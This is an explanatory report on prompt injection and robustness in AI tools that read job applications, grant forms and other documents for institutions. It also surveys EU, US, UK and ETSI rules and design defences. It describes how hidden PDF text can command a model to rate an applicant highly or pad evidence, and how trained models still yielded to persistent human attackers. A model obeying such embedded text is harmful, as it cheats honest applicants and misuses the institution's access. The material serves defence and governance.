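# Security and robustness of AI tools that process documents for institutions

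## How institutions use AI to process documents, and what can go wrong

Courts, employers, banks, universities and public agencies now use AI to read documents that outsiders send them. The software extracts names and amounts from forms, summarises long files, sorts documents into queues and sometimes scores them. Many of the people who write these documents, such as job applicants, litigants, borrowers and companies bidding for contracts, have a stake in the result. Some of them will try to influence the software as well as the official who relies on it. Others will send a crooked scan or a form in an unexpected language, which may cause errors that nobody intended. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working correctly when inputs are hostile, damaged or unlike those its designers expected.

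Government use has grown quickly. For *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), the National Association of State Chief Information Officers surveyed the technology chiefs of 51 US states and territories in the summer of 2025. Of these, 82% said employees in their organisations used generative AI in daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The figure covers the technology offices themselves, which probably adopt AI sooner than other departments. States use the tools to review and summarise legislation and contracts, among other things, and some use them to analyse suppliers' bids. Cities have similar projects. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) describes a system in San José, California, that checks contractors' submissions for missing information and drafts the reply.

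A city grants office might receive 10,000 applications a month from community groups and small businesses. Reading each one for ten minutes would take almost 1,700 hours, or full-time work for about ten people. The office might buy a tool that extracts fields such as the applicant's name and the sum requested, writes a half-page summary, and suggests a high, medium or low priority. A case officer would see all of this on one screen and make the decision. An institution that uses an AI system, like this office, is called the deployer, and the company that sells the tool is called the provider.

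### One file through the document pipeline

The tool is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates which token is likely to come next from everything in its input so far, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. It produces summaries, extracted fields and priority ratings in this same way. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an expert at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model therefore has no built-in way to tell the office's instructions from an applicant's sentences.

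The model is only one part of the document pipeline, which runs from the uploaded file to the result. Suppose a neighbourhood sports club asks for $8,000 to repair its roof. The treasurer fills in the web form and attaches a PDF with a budget and two letters of support. On upload, ordinary security software scans the attachment for malicious code, but it lets a misleading sentence through because the sentence contains no code.

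Text extraction comes next. A PDF stores its characters together with directions for where on the page to draw them, how large, and in what colour. A viewer program follows these directions to display the page. An extraction program collects the characters and usually discards the directions, so the model receives a line in the same colour as the background as ordinary text, even though a person viewing the page can't see it. One of the detectors that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* compares a picture of each page with the extracted text and looks for words that appear only in the text.

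A scanned attachment may contain no stored characters, so the tool uses optical character recognition (OCR) to identify the letters from the image of the page. OCR works from roughly what a person sees, which narrows the gap between what the tool reads and what a person reads, but it also makes mistakes, and a smudge can turn $8,000 into $3,000. Scanning software often adds an invisible layer of recognised text so that people can search the file. Invisible text is therefore common in innocent documents, and the detectors that Zhang and colleagues built must distinguish deliberately hidden passages from harmless artefacts.

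The tool may then search the office's own records for related material and add what it finds to the model's input. For the sports club, this retrieval step might bring in the funding rules and the club's application from last year. The summary becomes better informed, but text from one file can now be included when the tool processes another. Last year's applications also came from outsiders, so they remain untrusted content even after a year in the archive. Untrusted content is any text, image or metadata (details such as title and author that travel with a file) that someone outside the institution could have written or altered.

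Before the model runs, the tool combines everything into a single input. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer's tool, where the trusted prompt is an instruction to summarize a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the text of the CV follows as untrusted data. The grants tool also combines the office's instructions, the retrieved passages and what the club wrote.

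The output goes to both people and other software. The officer reads the summary and the suggested priority. A database receives the extracted fields, and another program checks that the request falls under the limit for small grants. An extraction error carries through the later steps, and an officer with a fluent summary and hundreds more files waiting has little reason to open the original.

### Prompt injection

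Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's aims instead of its operator's or user's. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the tool, as when a member of the public gets a customer-service chatbot to ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the input is in material the model reads, such as a file or an email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they wrote, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person using the model. They showed that an attacker could plant text where a model was likely to retrieve it, and so affect other people's systems remotely. Their attacks worked against code-completion tools, Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing chat, and applications they had built for the demonstrations.

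Attacks on document pipelines are nearly always indirect, meaning that they come from someone other than the tool's user. The user of the grants tool is a case officer who has no wish to manipulate it. The applicant never logs in to the tool, so even an attack that the applicant types into the web form is indirect. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) rates prompt injection as a likely growing threat to American state and local governments, partly because they have adopted generative AI so widely.

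Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways hidden text can influence the model in the résumés they studied. Instruction injection gives the model a command, such as to rate the applicant highly. Data injection adds false or padded content, such as a list of skills, without giving a command. In the grants office, this might be an invisible list of accreditations and past awards, which the software would take into account but an officer would not see and so could not question.

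This difference matters for defence because a filter that looks for commands will not catch data injection, where the model does what the office asked but relies on false evidence. *ResumeShield* (2026), which presents a public benchmark for attacks on AI résumé screening, cites work on real résumés which found that invented qualifications can succeed more reliably than commands. Many pipelines sort a résumé into fields before scoring it, and a list of skills fits the skills field, while a command may not fit any field. The grants tool also extracts fields, so its designers should expect the same pattern.

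Definitions of prompt injection vary. *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, defines it as malicious instructions, which would exclude data injection. A provider could truthfully tell the grants office that its product blocks prompt injection in FINRA's sense, even if the product would let a padded application through.

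### Hostile files and merely unusual ones

Many of the files that cause errors in the grants tool will come from honest applicants. They may send a phone photograph of a budget, a table that runs across two pages, or ninety pages where the form asks for five. An applicant might even paste in the city's own guidance for assessors, which contains instructions the model might then follow. Greshake and colleagues noted early incidents in which retrieved text had accidentally triggered unwanted behaviour.

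Unusual files and hostile ones can look alike and trigger the same weakness, but they call for different tests. Unusual files arrive as part of the normal mix from the city's applicants, so the office can check a sample of 500 files, count the errors, and expect a broadly similar rate next month. An attacker looks for a kind of file that the tool gets wrong in the attacker's favour, and sends only that kind. A tool that errs on 1% of ordinary applications may fail nearly every time against an attacker who has found the right weakness, and its average error rate on ordinary files would not reveal this.

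Accidental errors are likely to affect applicants with poor scanners or limited English more than others, because these applicants tend to send more of the files that the tool misreads. A low overall error rate can therefore hide a high rate for them.

### Distorted results, leaked data and unauthorised actions

Every tool that reads untrusted content can produce a distorted summary or score. In grant review, for example, a summary might omit a conflict of interest, or a weak project might move from low priority to high. Because the grants budget is fixed, an honest applicant then loses the money. Institutions most want summaries of large documents, but Greshake and colleagues warned that the danger grows when the user cannot easily check the information, as with a document of that size.

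A tool can leak private data only if it has access to that data, such as other applicants' bank details, and some of its output reaches an outsider. A summariser that can read only one file and sends its output only to staff can leak little. By contrast, Greshake and colleagues described an assistant that reads incoming email, has access to personal data and can send email.

An AI tool can take an unauthorised action only if it has the power to act. FINRA distinguishes simple chatbots from AI agents, which can reach several databases, use other software and carry out tasks without human supervision. An agent in the grants office might send award letters or update payment records. FINRA points out that an attacker who steers such an agent does not need to break into anything, because the agent already has legitimate access. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls a model in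 this position an "inherently confusable deputy", because it holds powers on the institution's behalf and an outsider can trick it into using them.

The table sets five possible versions of the grants tool beside these harms.

| Version of the tool | Distorted result | Leaked data | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts fields from one file | Yes | Little to leak beyond the file itself | Only if other software acts on the fields |
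| Summarises one file and suggests a priority | Yes | Little to leak beyond the file itself | Only if the priority triggers an automatic decision |
| Also searches past applications | Yes, and one file can distort the result for another | Yes, if the output reaches an outsider | As in the row above |
| Drafts replies for staff to send | Yes | Yes, if it can reach other files and the officer misses the leak | Only if a person approves it |
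| Sends replies and changes records itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

San José's tool for contractors' submissions resembles the version that drafts replies. The text it writes is meant for the same outsider who supplied the input, so the security risk depends largely on what other records the tool can access.

### Secure against whom, and for what

A claim that a tool is secure is clear only if it specifies an attacker and a use. Security researchers set these out in a threat model. The threat model in Zhang and colleagues' study describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The attacker is a job applicant who wants a better result from the screening software, with nothing visible to a human reader. The applicant has full control over the PDF and knows that employers screen by machine, but cannot see the system's design or test it.

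That describes most grant applicants well enough, but not a consultant who writes 300 applications a year and compares the outcomes, or somebody who buys the same product and tests applications on it. Either could mount an adaptive attack, which changes in response to the defence. A tool that holds up well against a lone applicant may therefore do badly against the consultant.

How an office uses an AI tool matters as much as the tool itself. Suppose the tool gives the wrong priority to 2% of applications, or 200 a month. If officers eventually read every file and the priority only sets the order, they read those 200 applications too early or too late. If the office instead uses the same tool to automatically reject every low-priority application, many of those errors become wrong decisions about money.

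Institutions work through such questions in a repeating cycle called risk management. The grants office first identifies the risks by asking who writes the files, what the tool can reach, and what happens to its output. It then measures them, and can use planted test files to estimate the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If it has a filter for hidden text, it also counts false positives, the harmless documents that the filter flags. FINRA observes that small firms typically buy a tool whose provider manages the security controls. A city office may well be in the same position, and the provider will not have tested the tool on the office's forms, its archive or its applicants' scans.

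After measuring the risks, the office can take steps to reduce them. It might cut off the tool's access to payment records, following the principle of least privilege, under which a tool has only the data and powers its task needs. It might also show officers the original page beside the summary. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* lists similar advice from the Center for Internet Security, including human approval before any action that involves sensitive data.

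Some risk will remain after all this, and someone with authority must accept or refuse it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the NCSC's advice to reduce both the risk and its impact, and to consider whether a language model suits the job at all if the system cannot tolerate the residual risk. In practice, it may be unclear who has the authority to decide. StateScoop reports that 78% of state technology chiefs had an AI governance framework in 2026, up from 65% a year before. But in a separate NASCIO survey of the officials who direct AI in 33 states and territories, only a little over half had the power to enforce compliance with AI policies, and three-quarters named a staff shortage among their biggest challenges.

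The decision to accept a tool can also become outdated. The provider may replace the model, the office may connect the tool to a new database, and applicants who hear that a machine reads their forms may start tailoring their answers to it. Monitoring means watching for such changes and starting the cycle again when one makes the earlier measurements unreliable. For instance, staff can review logs and re-read a random sample of files by hand each month.

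## What laws, standards and regulators require

Some institutions are legally required to keep identifying, measuring and reducing risk, or soon will be. The European Union's AI Act binds both the companies that sell AI systems and the institutions that use them, although its main rules for document tools apply only from December 2027. In the United States, federal agencies must follow instructions from the White House budget office, while cities and private employers rely mostly on voluntary guidance to secure their AI tools. The United Kingdom has a voluntary code. Standards bodies have added more detailed requirements, which a provider must meet only if a law or contract requires it.

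None of these texts sets a pass mark for prompt injection, such as a maximum attack success rate. An institution has to set its own or accept the provider's.

### Which document tools count as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), AI can fall into this class either because it is in a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Most document tools that qualify do so through Annex III. The list includes software that filters job applications, decides on university admission, marks exams, assesses a person's creditworthiness or evaluates eligibility for essential public benefits. It also includes software that helps judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not software for purely administrative court work such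 as anonymising judgments.

Article 6 exempts a tool with a listed use from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. The Act's preamble gives examples that resemble the early steps of a document pipeline, such as turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and indexing or searching files. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work. A tool that copies names and dates from benefit claims into a database might therefore be exempt, while one that ranks job applicants would not.

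This exemption depends on the tool's role in the decision, regardless of who writes its input, although a field extractor processes the same untrusted content as a ranking tool. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and, according to the law firm Arendt, took comments on them until 23 July.

If the city grants office were in the EU, its tool would probably fall outside the high-risk list, because the entry on benefits concerns individual people and the office's applicants are clubs and small businesses. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of software outside the high-risk class whose biases can restrict people's rights. The amendment lets providers and deployers of such tools process sensitive data, such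 as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An office could use that power to check whether its tool misreads one group's applications more often than another's.

### What providers and deployers must do

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Before selling the system, it must also test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. A maximum attack success rate could be one of these thresholds, but the provider chooses the number, and the Act does not specifically require one for prompt injection.

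The main rule on security, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article's fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, which would include a crooked scan or a table split across two pages. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to these, for instance by having a backup. The fifth paragraph covers outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's measures against them must suit the circumstances and risks and, where appropriate, address poisoned training data, attacks on confidentiality and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

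A command hidden in a CV fits that last description well, although Article 15 does not name prompt injection. Data injection is a harder case because the model follows no hostile command. A provider could argue that the dishonest applicant is at fault, but an employer could reply that a tool is vulnerable if it scores text that no human reader can see. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies broader legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and compares the article's terms with those used in machine-learning research.

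Article 13 requires the provider to tell customers, in the instructions for use, the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which it tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect them. A university buying an exam-marking tool could therefore ask which attacks the provider tried, on what kinds of file, and with what results.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an institution that deploys a high-risk system to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The institution must monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk of the kind the Act covers, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions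 about them. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Article 26 does not require a deployer to run its own attacks on a tool before adopting it. A private company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its public authorities.

One duty applies whatever the level of risk. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. Under the Omnibus, they now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. For a grants office, this could include teaching case officers that a PDF may contain text they cannot see.

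### Postponed dates and missing standards

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review warns organisations not to mistake this delay for a general pause. The corresponding duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 required systems meant for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

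Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A harmonised standard on robustness or cybersecurity could therefore define "appropriate level" through specific tests.

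According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the harmonised standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work, so it does not give a buyer a test of whether a hidden command can change a score.

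The process has also been criticised for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to develop the standards more openly. This matters to institutions because most have no seat on the committees that will, in effect, decide what an appropriate level is. Meanwhile, some national authorities have published their own advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a guide to conformity assessment, which it describes as non-binding and plans to revise as the standards develop.

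### Federal rules and NIST guidance in the United States

The strongest US rules concern the federal government's own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda to agencies. The first, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model must test it in other ways, for example by sending it inputs and observing the outputs. Senior officials can grant waivers. The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing, including the contract terms agencies should seek.

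Memorandum M-25-21 would cover many tools that assess claims for federal benefits. It requires tests that reflect the conditions an agency expects in real use. For a tool that reads claimants' files, those conditions ought to include hostile documents. However, the memorandum sets no minimum result for the tests, and it does not bind a city grants office.

Most of the technical guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is voluntary and divides the work into four functions. An institution assigns responsibility (govern), identifies the context and the risks (map), assesses the risks (measure), and addresses them in order of priority (manage). Measuring includes evaluating and documenting a system's security and resilience. The framework explicitly leaves the tolerable level of risk to each organisation.

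In a separate report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The 2025 edition treats indirect prompt injection as its own class and describes how it can disrupt a system, corrupt its output or expose private data. Buyers and providers can use the report as a common vocabulary. A contract that refers to NIST's definition of indirect prompt injection is clearer than one that promises protection from "AI attacks". The report also discusses defences and their limits, but it does not grade products.

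NIST is preparing more specific instructions for AI. Federal agencies already choose their security measures from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which covers areas including access rights and logging. An overlay adapts this catalogue to a particular technology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned overlays for AI. The agency renamed them in October 2026, after an executive order instructing departments to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no finished overlay.

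A document tool can fall into more than one of the planned categories. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives résumé review and credit underwriting as examples of predictive AI, which learns from past data to forecast or classify. Generative AI, which produces new text, has a separate overlay. A résumé screener built on a language model does both, since it writes a summary and suggests a ranking. An agency with such a tool would be wise to consult both overlays, because a list of measures for a conventional statistical model could easily omit defenses against commands hidden in documents.

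In its guidance on prompt injection, FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms, explains how the danger varies with a firm's size. At a small firm that buys its tools, the vendor's security rules may differ from the firm's own, and the risk grows if the tool can reach internal systems. A midsize firm might expose customer data or compromise its compliance monitoring. The guidance creates no new duties and does not specify a level of testing, but FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as they do to other technology. For example, a firm that lets an AI tool handle customer complaints is still responsible for supervising that work.

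### The British code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The government always intended the code to become an international standard and submitted it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). On the accompanying page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the government promised to update the code to match whatever ETSI adopted.

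ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the European standard EN 304 223. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until the end of September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The standard is not harmonised under the AI Act, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption of compliance with Article 15.

The ETSI standard is the most useful of these texts for an institution that wants a checklist. It defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs to cause errors or unintended outcomes. This definition covers data injection, which FINRA's definition of prompt injection leaves out. The standard also applies directly to the grants office, which it classes as a "system operator" with duties alongside the developer's.

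The developer and the operator must both design and implement the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. They must follow the principle of least privilege, giving the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The operator must investigate an outside provider before working with it, test the system before deployment with the developer's support, and log what the system and its users do. If the developer finds a threat it cannot resolve, it must tell the operator, who must tell the staff who use the tool. A provider that knows its summariser sometimes follows hidden commands, and cannot fix this, would therefore have to tell the operator.

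The standard marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". It requires testing but only recommends using independent testers and repeating the security evaluation after a major update, although a new model could easily invalidate earlier results. Operators must keep logs, but the standard only recommends that they analyse them. A provider that claims to conform may therefore have met every requirement with tests that its own staff ran on a model it has since replaced.

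The standard leaves the operator to decide how strong the safeguards should be, and the operator may weigh the cost of each one against its own tolerance for risk. The standard also states that an elevated risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation has applied the safeguards, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

### What a certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, applies to the organisation that develops or uses AI. To conform, the organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify this management system within a stated scope. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has a process for dealing with prompt injection if it identifies the risk. It does not show that anyone tested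 the product by attacking it, and the scope may exclude the product the institution is buying.

The EU's CE marking applies to the product, but for most document tools it relies on the provider's own assessment. Providers of hiring, credit, education, benefits and court systems assess their own compliance and sign the declaration of conformity without review by an outside body. Jacobs et al., in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, question whether several of the Act's assessment procedures suit AI systems at all.

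| Evidence a provider may offer | Who vouches for it | What it attests |
|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity for a hiring or benefits tool | The provider | The product meets the Act's requirements, with test thresholds that the provider chose |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside auditor | The organisation runs a management system for AI within the stated scope |
| Statement of conformity with ETSI EN 304 223 | The provider or an outside assessor | The required security measures are in place and testing has happened |
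| Claim to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The organisation | It has adopted some or all of the voluntary practices, for which NIST issues no certificate |

Even an outside assessor may check little more than paperwork. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the legal duty into yes-or-no questions, including whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. The answer could be yes whether the tool resisted 99% of attacks or 40%.

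A certificate also covers a system as it was at a particular time, and providers often change the model behind a product. ETSI has tried to address this with a further specification, TS 104 008, on continuous auditing. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* describes it as a framework for repeatedly assessing systems that change over time, which should help providers comply with the AI Act. An institution needs to know which version of the tool the assessor examined and whether the provider has replaced the model since.

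### Should there be a pass mark?

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave the level open. The same attack success rate can pose very different risks in different offices. If the law allowed a rate of 1%, an ordinary applicant who tries once would have one chance in a hundred of succeeding. A consultant who files 300 applications a year, with the same chance each time, would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That success matters far more if the tool approves payments than if it only sets the reading order. Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in Article 15 because the measures must suit the risks and circumstances.

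A single limit on the rate of successful attacks would also be hard to define. A hidden command that makes a tool recommend a rejected candidate clearly counts as a successful attack, but it is less clear how to count a padded skills list that raises a score from 71 to 74. Providers could tune their products to resist a fixed list of test attacks, and the products could still fail against an attacker who adapts. The law could not simply require a rate of zero if the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is right that it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection.

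An open-ended standard lets the provider choose its own tests and decide what counts as passing. Two providers might each report that 2% of attacks succeeded, but if one spent an afternoon trying a public list of commands and the other had specialists work for a month, a buyer would have little basis for comparing the results. Unlike a large bank, a small grants office usually cannot commission its own tests, and it is unlikely to persuade a provider to accept a stricter threshold than other customers get. The people who bear the remaining risk have even less influence. For example, an honest job applicant who loses a place to someone who hid text in a CV had no say in whether that risk was acceptable.

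The arguments against a pass mark apply most strongly to a single number for every tool and much less to a common test method, which would let each institution set its own threshold and still compare products. ETSI already has such a method for internet-connected consumer devices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, ETSI's standard specifies outcomes and lets manufacturers choose how to meet them, while a companion specification gives testers a method that makes their results comparable.

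A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to set out how to test AI systems against EN 304 223. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, published by the British trade association techUK, listed it as still in development in January 2026. Testing a language model against an attacker is harder than checking whether a doorbell camera has an easily guessed password, because the result depends on how hard the tester tries. A useful method would have to specify which attacks to try, how many attempts to make, over how many days, and how much the tester knows about the tool's defences.

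## The theory: why models confuse documents with instructions, and what system design can guarantee

A common test method would let buyers compare tools, but a good result would show only that a tool resisted the attacks in the test. To guarantee that a hidden command never works, a provider needs a mechanism that makes success impossible. Databases have such a mechanism against a similar attack, but language models do not. Today's guarantees therefore come from the software around the model and cover only some of the possible harms.

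### Why databases have a cure and language models do not

Suppose the city's website has a search box where visitors look up a grant by the applicant's name. The database behind it takes commands in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor can then type punctuation that ends the name early, followed by their own command, which the database will run. This attack, called SQL injection, can expose or delete every record.

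Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which work without anyone having to recognise the attack. They write the command in advance, with a placeholder for the name, and the program sends the command and the name to the database separately. Whatever the visitor types can only fill the placeholder, so the database treats even a valid SQL command as a name to search for.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both attacks exploit a mixture of trusted and untrusted text (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar cure. Developers can prevent SQL injection by using placeholders, which keep data separate from commands,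 but a language model has no equivalent. Software can label the office's instructions and the applicant's document, but the labels and both texts reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Training can make the model give the labels more weight, but nothing guarantees that it will follow them. Filters, special training and markers around document text are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that, in David C's view, the technology itself lacks.

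This is an argument about how current models work, not a proof. It does not imply that every attack succeeds, or that nobody could invent a model with a separate channel for commands. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for SQL injection. The practical worry is that institutions are now adding language models to their software much as websites added databases. By the time SQL injection peaked around 2010, websites already depended on databases and few had protected themselves.

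Even a separate channel might not solve the problem, because the same words can be information in one setting and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that an assistant retrieves for its user. The email is plain information in one conversation, but in another the identical text implies a request to share project details, against the company's rules. A database can store a name without interpreting it, but the grants tool has to interpret an application to summarise it. If a club writes "please contact our treasurer about the budget", the office probably wants the summary to include that request.

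### Training a model to rank instructions

AI companies try to make models better at telling documents from instructions by training them on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority. The version used at OpenAI in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) puts the system's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's requests, and last any text from tools, such as a search result or a retrieved file.

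The ranking works by elimination, starting from every possible response. The highest-ranked instruction removes the responses that would break it, and each lower instruction narrows what remains. If a lower instruction would leave no response, the model should ignore it. For example, the model should ignore an instruction in a document to reveal a secret PIN when the system's rules forbid revealing it.

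If the office instructs the grants tool to suggest a high, medium or low priority, a hidden request for "high" in an application doesn't conflict with that instruction, so a literal reading of the rule would let the model follow the request. The office would have to add that requests inside an application never count. The developer must also put the application in the lowest-ranked position, because pasting it into the officer's own message would give the applicant's text the officer's rank.

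Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple tasks in which a low-ranked message is meant to make the model break a high-ranked rule. A second model wrote the hostile messages and revised them based on which ones failed, while a short program checked each answer and supplied the reward. On OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%. On a public benchmark, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

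People who could revise their attacks succeeded more often than the fixed set of attacks did. The researchers hired 127 people and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type, to be split among those who succeeded. They got the original model to break the rules in 36.2% of tasks and the trained one in 11.7%, after an average of 52 attempts per task. When Guo and colleagues added a second check on the model's output, the figure fell to 7.1%. These tasks tested conflicts between rules, so the percentages do not predict how often a hidden command in a grant application would work. They do show that a model can score perfectly on a fixed list of attacks and still fail regularly against a persistent person.

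Resistance can also depend on where the attack appears. In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) trained six versions of a small model to resist misleading follow-up messages while it solved school mathematics problems. The attacks succeeded 18% of the time on average as follow-up messages, and 53% of the time when the same text was presented as a retrieved document. Training on documents closed much of this gap. A provider that cites instruction-hierarchy training should therefore be able to say whether its tests put the attacks in uploaded files.

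Better ranking would not prevent data injection. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five visible questions and, in invisible text, several commands and a sixth question. Neither assistant carried out the commands, but both solved the sixth question. One noted that it was treating embedded notes as content, not instructions. Howard ran each version only once per assistant, so the test can't show how often this happens. It does illustrate how text can change a model's work without overriding anyone's instructions.

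Training is useful because it makes failures rarer, and an office that cannot change its tool's design may have few other defenses. But training works by changing the probabilities of different responses, and nobody can test every document an applicant might write.

### Designing around a vulnerable model

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model. They point out that computer vision researchers have not solved the problem of images altered to deceive software, despite more than a decade of work. Their guiding principle is that once a model has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant can meet this standard with current models, but think that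 a tool built for one job can.

The paper describes six patterns, which designers can combine.

| Pattern | How it limits the model | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a different action from the list, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads untrusted data | Change the content that those steps handle |
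| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns a tightly limited answer, and a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own file |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Change the content that the program handles |
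| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through anything derived from the request that remains |

Least privilege is the natural place for the grants office to start. David C recommends a simple version of it, in which a model's permissions drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An applicant cannot open other clubs' files or change payment records, so the model should not be able to do either while it reads an application.

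The office can then separate reading applications from all other work. A quarantined model, with no tools and no access to other files, reads one application and fills in a form with fixed fields. The sum requested must be a number, the project type must come from a list of eight, and the field for whether a budget is attached must be yes or no. Ordinary software rejects anything that does not fit. A hostile applicant can make the number wrong but cannot use it to pass a command to the next program. A free-text field can carry a command, so no model with tools or access to other files should read one.

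Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this approach to résumé screening. In the simplest design, one model reads all the résumés together, and hidden text in one can discredit the other candidates. In the safer design, a separate model reads each résumé and returns a score or fields such as years of experience, and a later step ranks the results. A dishonest candidate can still inflate their own entry but cannot change anyone else's.

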